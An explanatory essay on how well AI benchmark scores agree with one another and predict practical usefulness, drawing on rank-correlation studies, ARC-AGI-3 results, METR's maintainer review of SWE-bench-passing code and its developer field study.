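Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it, which required 1,464 separately trained models. The average τ rose to 0.76, meaning that two benchmarks put 88% of model pairs in the same order on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and τ for the two mathematics sets rose to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) made the rankings on those two sets agree without any training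 data, by using reinforcement learning to adapt the models at test time. Differences in how well models had been prepared for each benchmark therefore explain much of the disagreement.

For base models, a measure of how well they predicted text before the extra training also predicted their benchmark results after it. Zhang and colleagues therefore think the new rankings reflect something the models already had, rather than the identical training making them more alike.

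The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which makes their rankings more likely to agree, because the largest will beat the smallest on nearly anything. Leading models are much closer together, so their rankings may well agree less. The method also measures a model's potential after further training, which is useful to a company that plans to do that training. A customer who will use the model as sold needs the results without extra training, and the rankings based on those results disagree.

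### Predicting results on other kinds of test

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks rank more prominent models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories. A score in one subject therefore appears to predict results in other subjects nearly as well as it predicts results on other benchmarks in the same subject.

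Release dates inflate these figures, as Epoch AI itself warns. The comparison includes METR's time horizons, which run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. An invented example shows how far this can mislead:

| Model | Year | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 14 |
| B | 2023 | 24 | 10 |
| C | 2024 | 50 | 44 |
| D | 2024 | 54 | 40 |
| E | 2025 | 80 | 74 |
| F | 2025 | 84 | 70 |

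The rank correlation is 0.83, higher than Epoch AI's median. But the tests order every pair of models from the same year differently, and a buyer would normally be choosing between models from the same year.

The same caution applies to forecasts of long-horizon results. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fitted a line between Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The index accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The line gave Claude Opus 4.7 a horizon of 18.8 hours at 50% success and 2.6 hours at 80%. A close fit is unsurprising because both quantities rise steadily from one release to the next. The 18.8-hour estimate also lies in the range where METR considered its older task suite unreliable. A benchmark index can give a useful early estimate of a new model's horizon, but this fit is weak evidence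 that the index can distinguish between two models released at the same time.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents BenchPress, a program that estimates a model's missing benchmark scores from its known ones. On three separate collections of results, BenchPress was more accurate than guessing each benchmark's median score. The median is a weak baseline because it gives an old, small model the same prediction as a new, large one.

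Static scores were a poor guide to hidden-rule tests in the first half of 2026. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 60 out of 100 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind the leader. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the hidden-rule games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Three months after GPT-5.5 came out, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, about 18 times as much as GPT-5.5.

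The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* contrasts that result with OpenAI's statement that the same model had carried out a stage of another model's training by itself. The newsletter takes 7.8% to mean that GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer than one game in ten. But the score also falls with every wasted move, so the model may have solved more than that. Scores this close to zero are a poor measure of how far apart models are. Later results also depended heavily on how much of its earlier reasoning a model could keep, which a single-prompt test doesn't measure. The newer models scored higher on both static and hidden-rule tests, but the static scores didn't indicate how low the hidden-rule scores would start or how suddenly they would rise.

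### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

A criterion for coding benchmarks is easier to find, because maintainers of open-source projects accept or reject proposed changes, called pull requests (PRs), every day. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each one.

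The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR treated this as the highest rate a model could be expected to reach and divided the models' results by it. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even allowing for their inconsistency. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the reported problem.

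Models with similar benchmark scores also differed in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker.

Several features of the study could have widened or narrowed the gap. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a change after the first review. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. METR thinks better prompting might solve many of the problems, and doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. FrontierCode has since made a maintainer's standards part of the score.

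The evidence that the gap was growing is much weaker. Adjusted scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

### A field study of developers

Even acceptable code may not save time. In METR's field study from early 2025, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The result surprised METR and other experts because the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

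Both could be true. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks that take an hour each, and a model produces code that passes the tests on ten of them but is acceptable on only five. Prompting the model and reviewing its work takes 20 minutes per task, or 6 hours 40 minutes. The developer then does the other 15 tasks by hand, for a total of 21 hours 40 minutes, compared with 20 hours without the model. If all ten passing solutions had been acceptable, the total would have been 16 hours 40 minutes.

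These numbers are invented, and METR says only that the maintainers' verdicts make the slowdown slightly less surprising. The field study is also a single measurement with models that are now long out of date. It shows that a high benchmark score didn't guarantee a productivity gain in 2025, but it doesn't measure how much the large benchmark gains since then have helped developers.

### General ability or tasks that are easy to check

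One interpretation of this evidence is that the scores reflect a real general capability. Models that do well in one subject tend to do well in others, and part of that pattern remained when Kearns controlled for size. The pattern became stronger when Zhang and colleagues gave the models equal practice, after which a single component accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. If models were only learning separate tricks for each test, there would be no obvious reason for equal practice on each test to make the rankings more similar across tests.

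Alternatively, scores may mostly reflect progress on work that software can check. Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which is simplest when software can check them. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: Epoch AI's capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures rely mainly on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

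The fourth measure, based on the machine learning tasks in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A program marks WeirdML too, so this result doesn't fit the second reading neatly. Epoch AI attributes the lack of acceleration to the test's setup, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and which developers hadn't concentrated on in training. The analysis could also have missed a change, because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

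Both readings could be true, since a general capability could grow while checkable skills grow faster. The correlations can't show how much each contributes, because nearly all the benchmarks they draw on have answers that software can check. Strong agreement between a mathematics test and a coding test is good evidence about those two skills, but much weaker evidence about legal advice or research planning, where METR's judgement tasks suggest that models are improving from a lower level. A better test would compare models released within a few months of each other on work that experts mark without knowing its source. METR's maintainer study comes closest, but it covers only five models and one kind of work.
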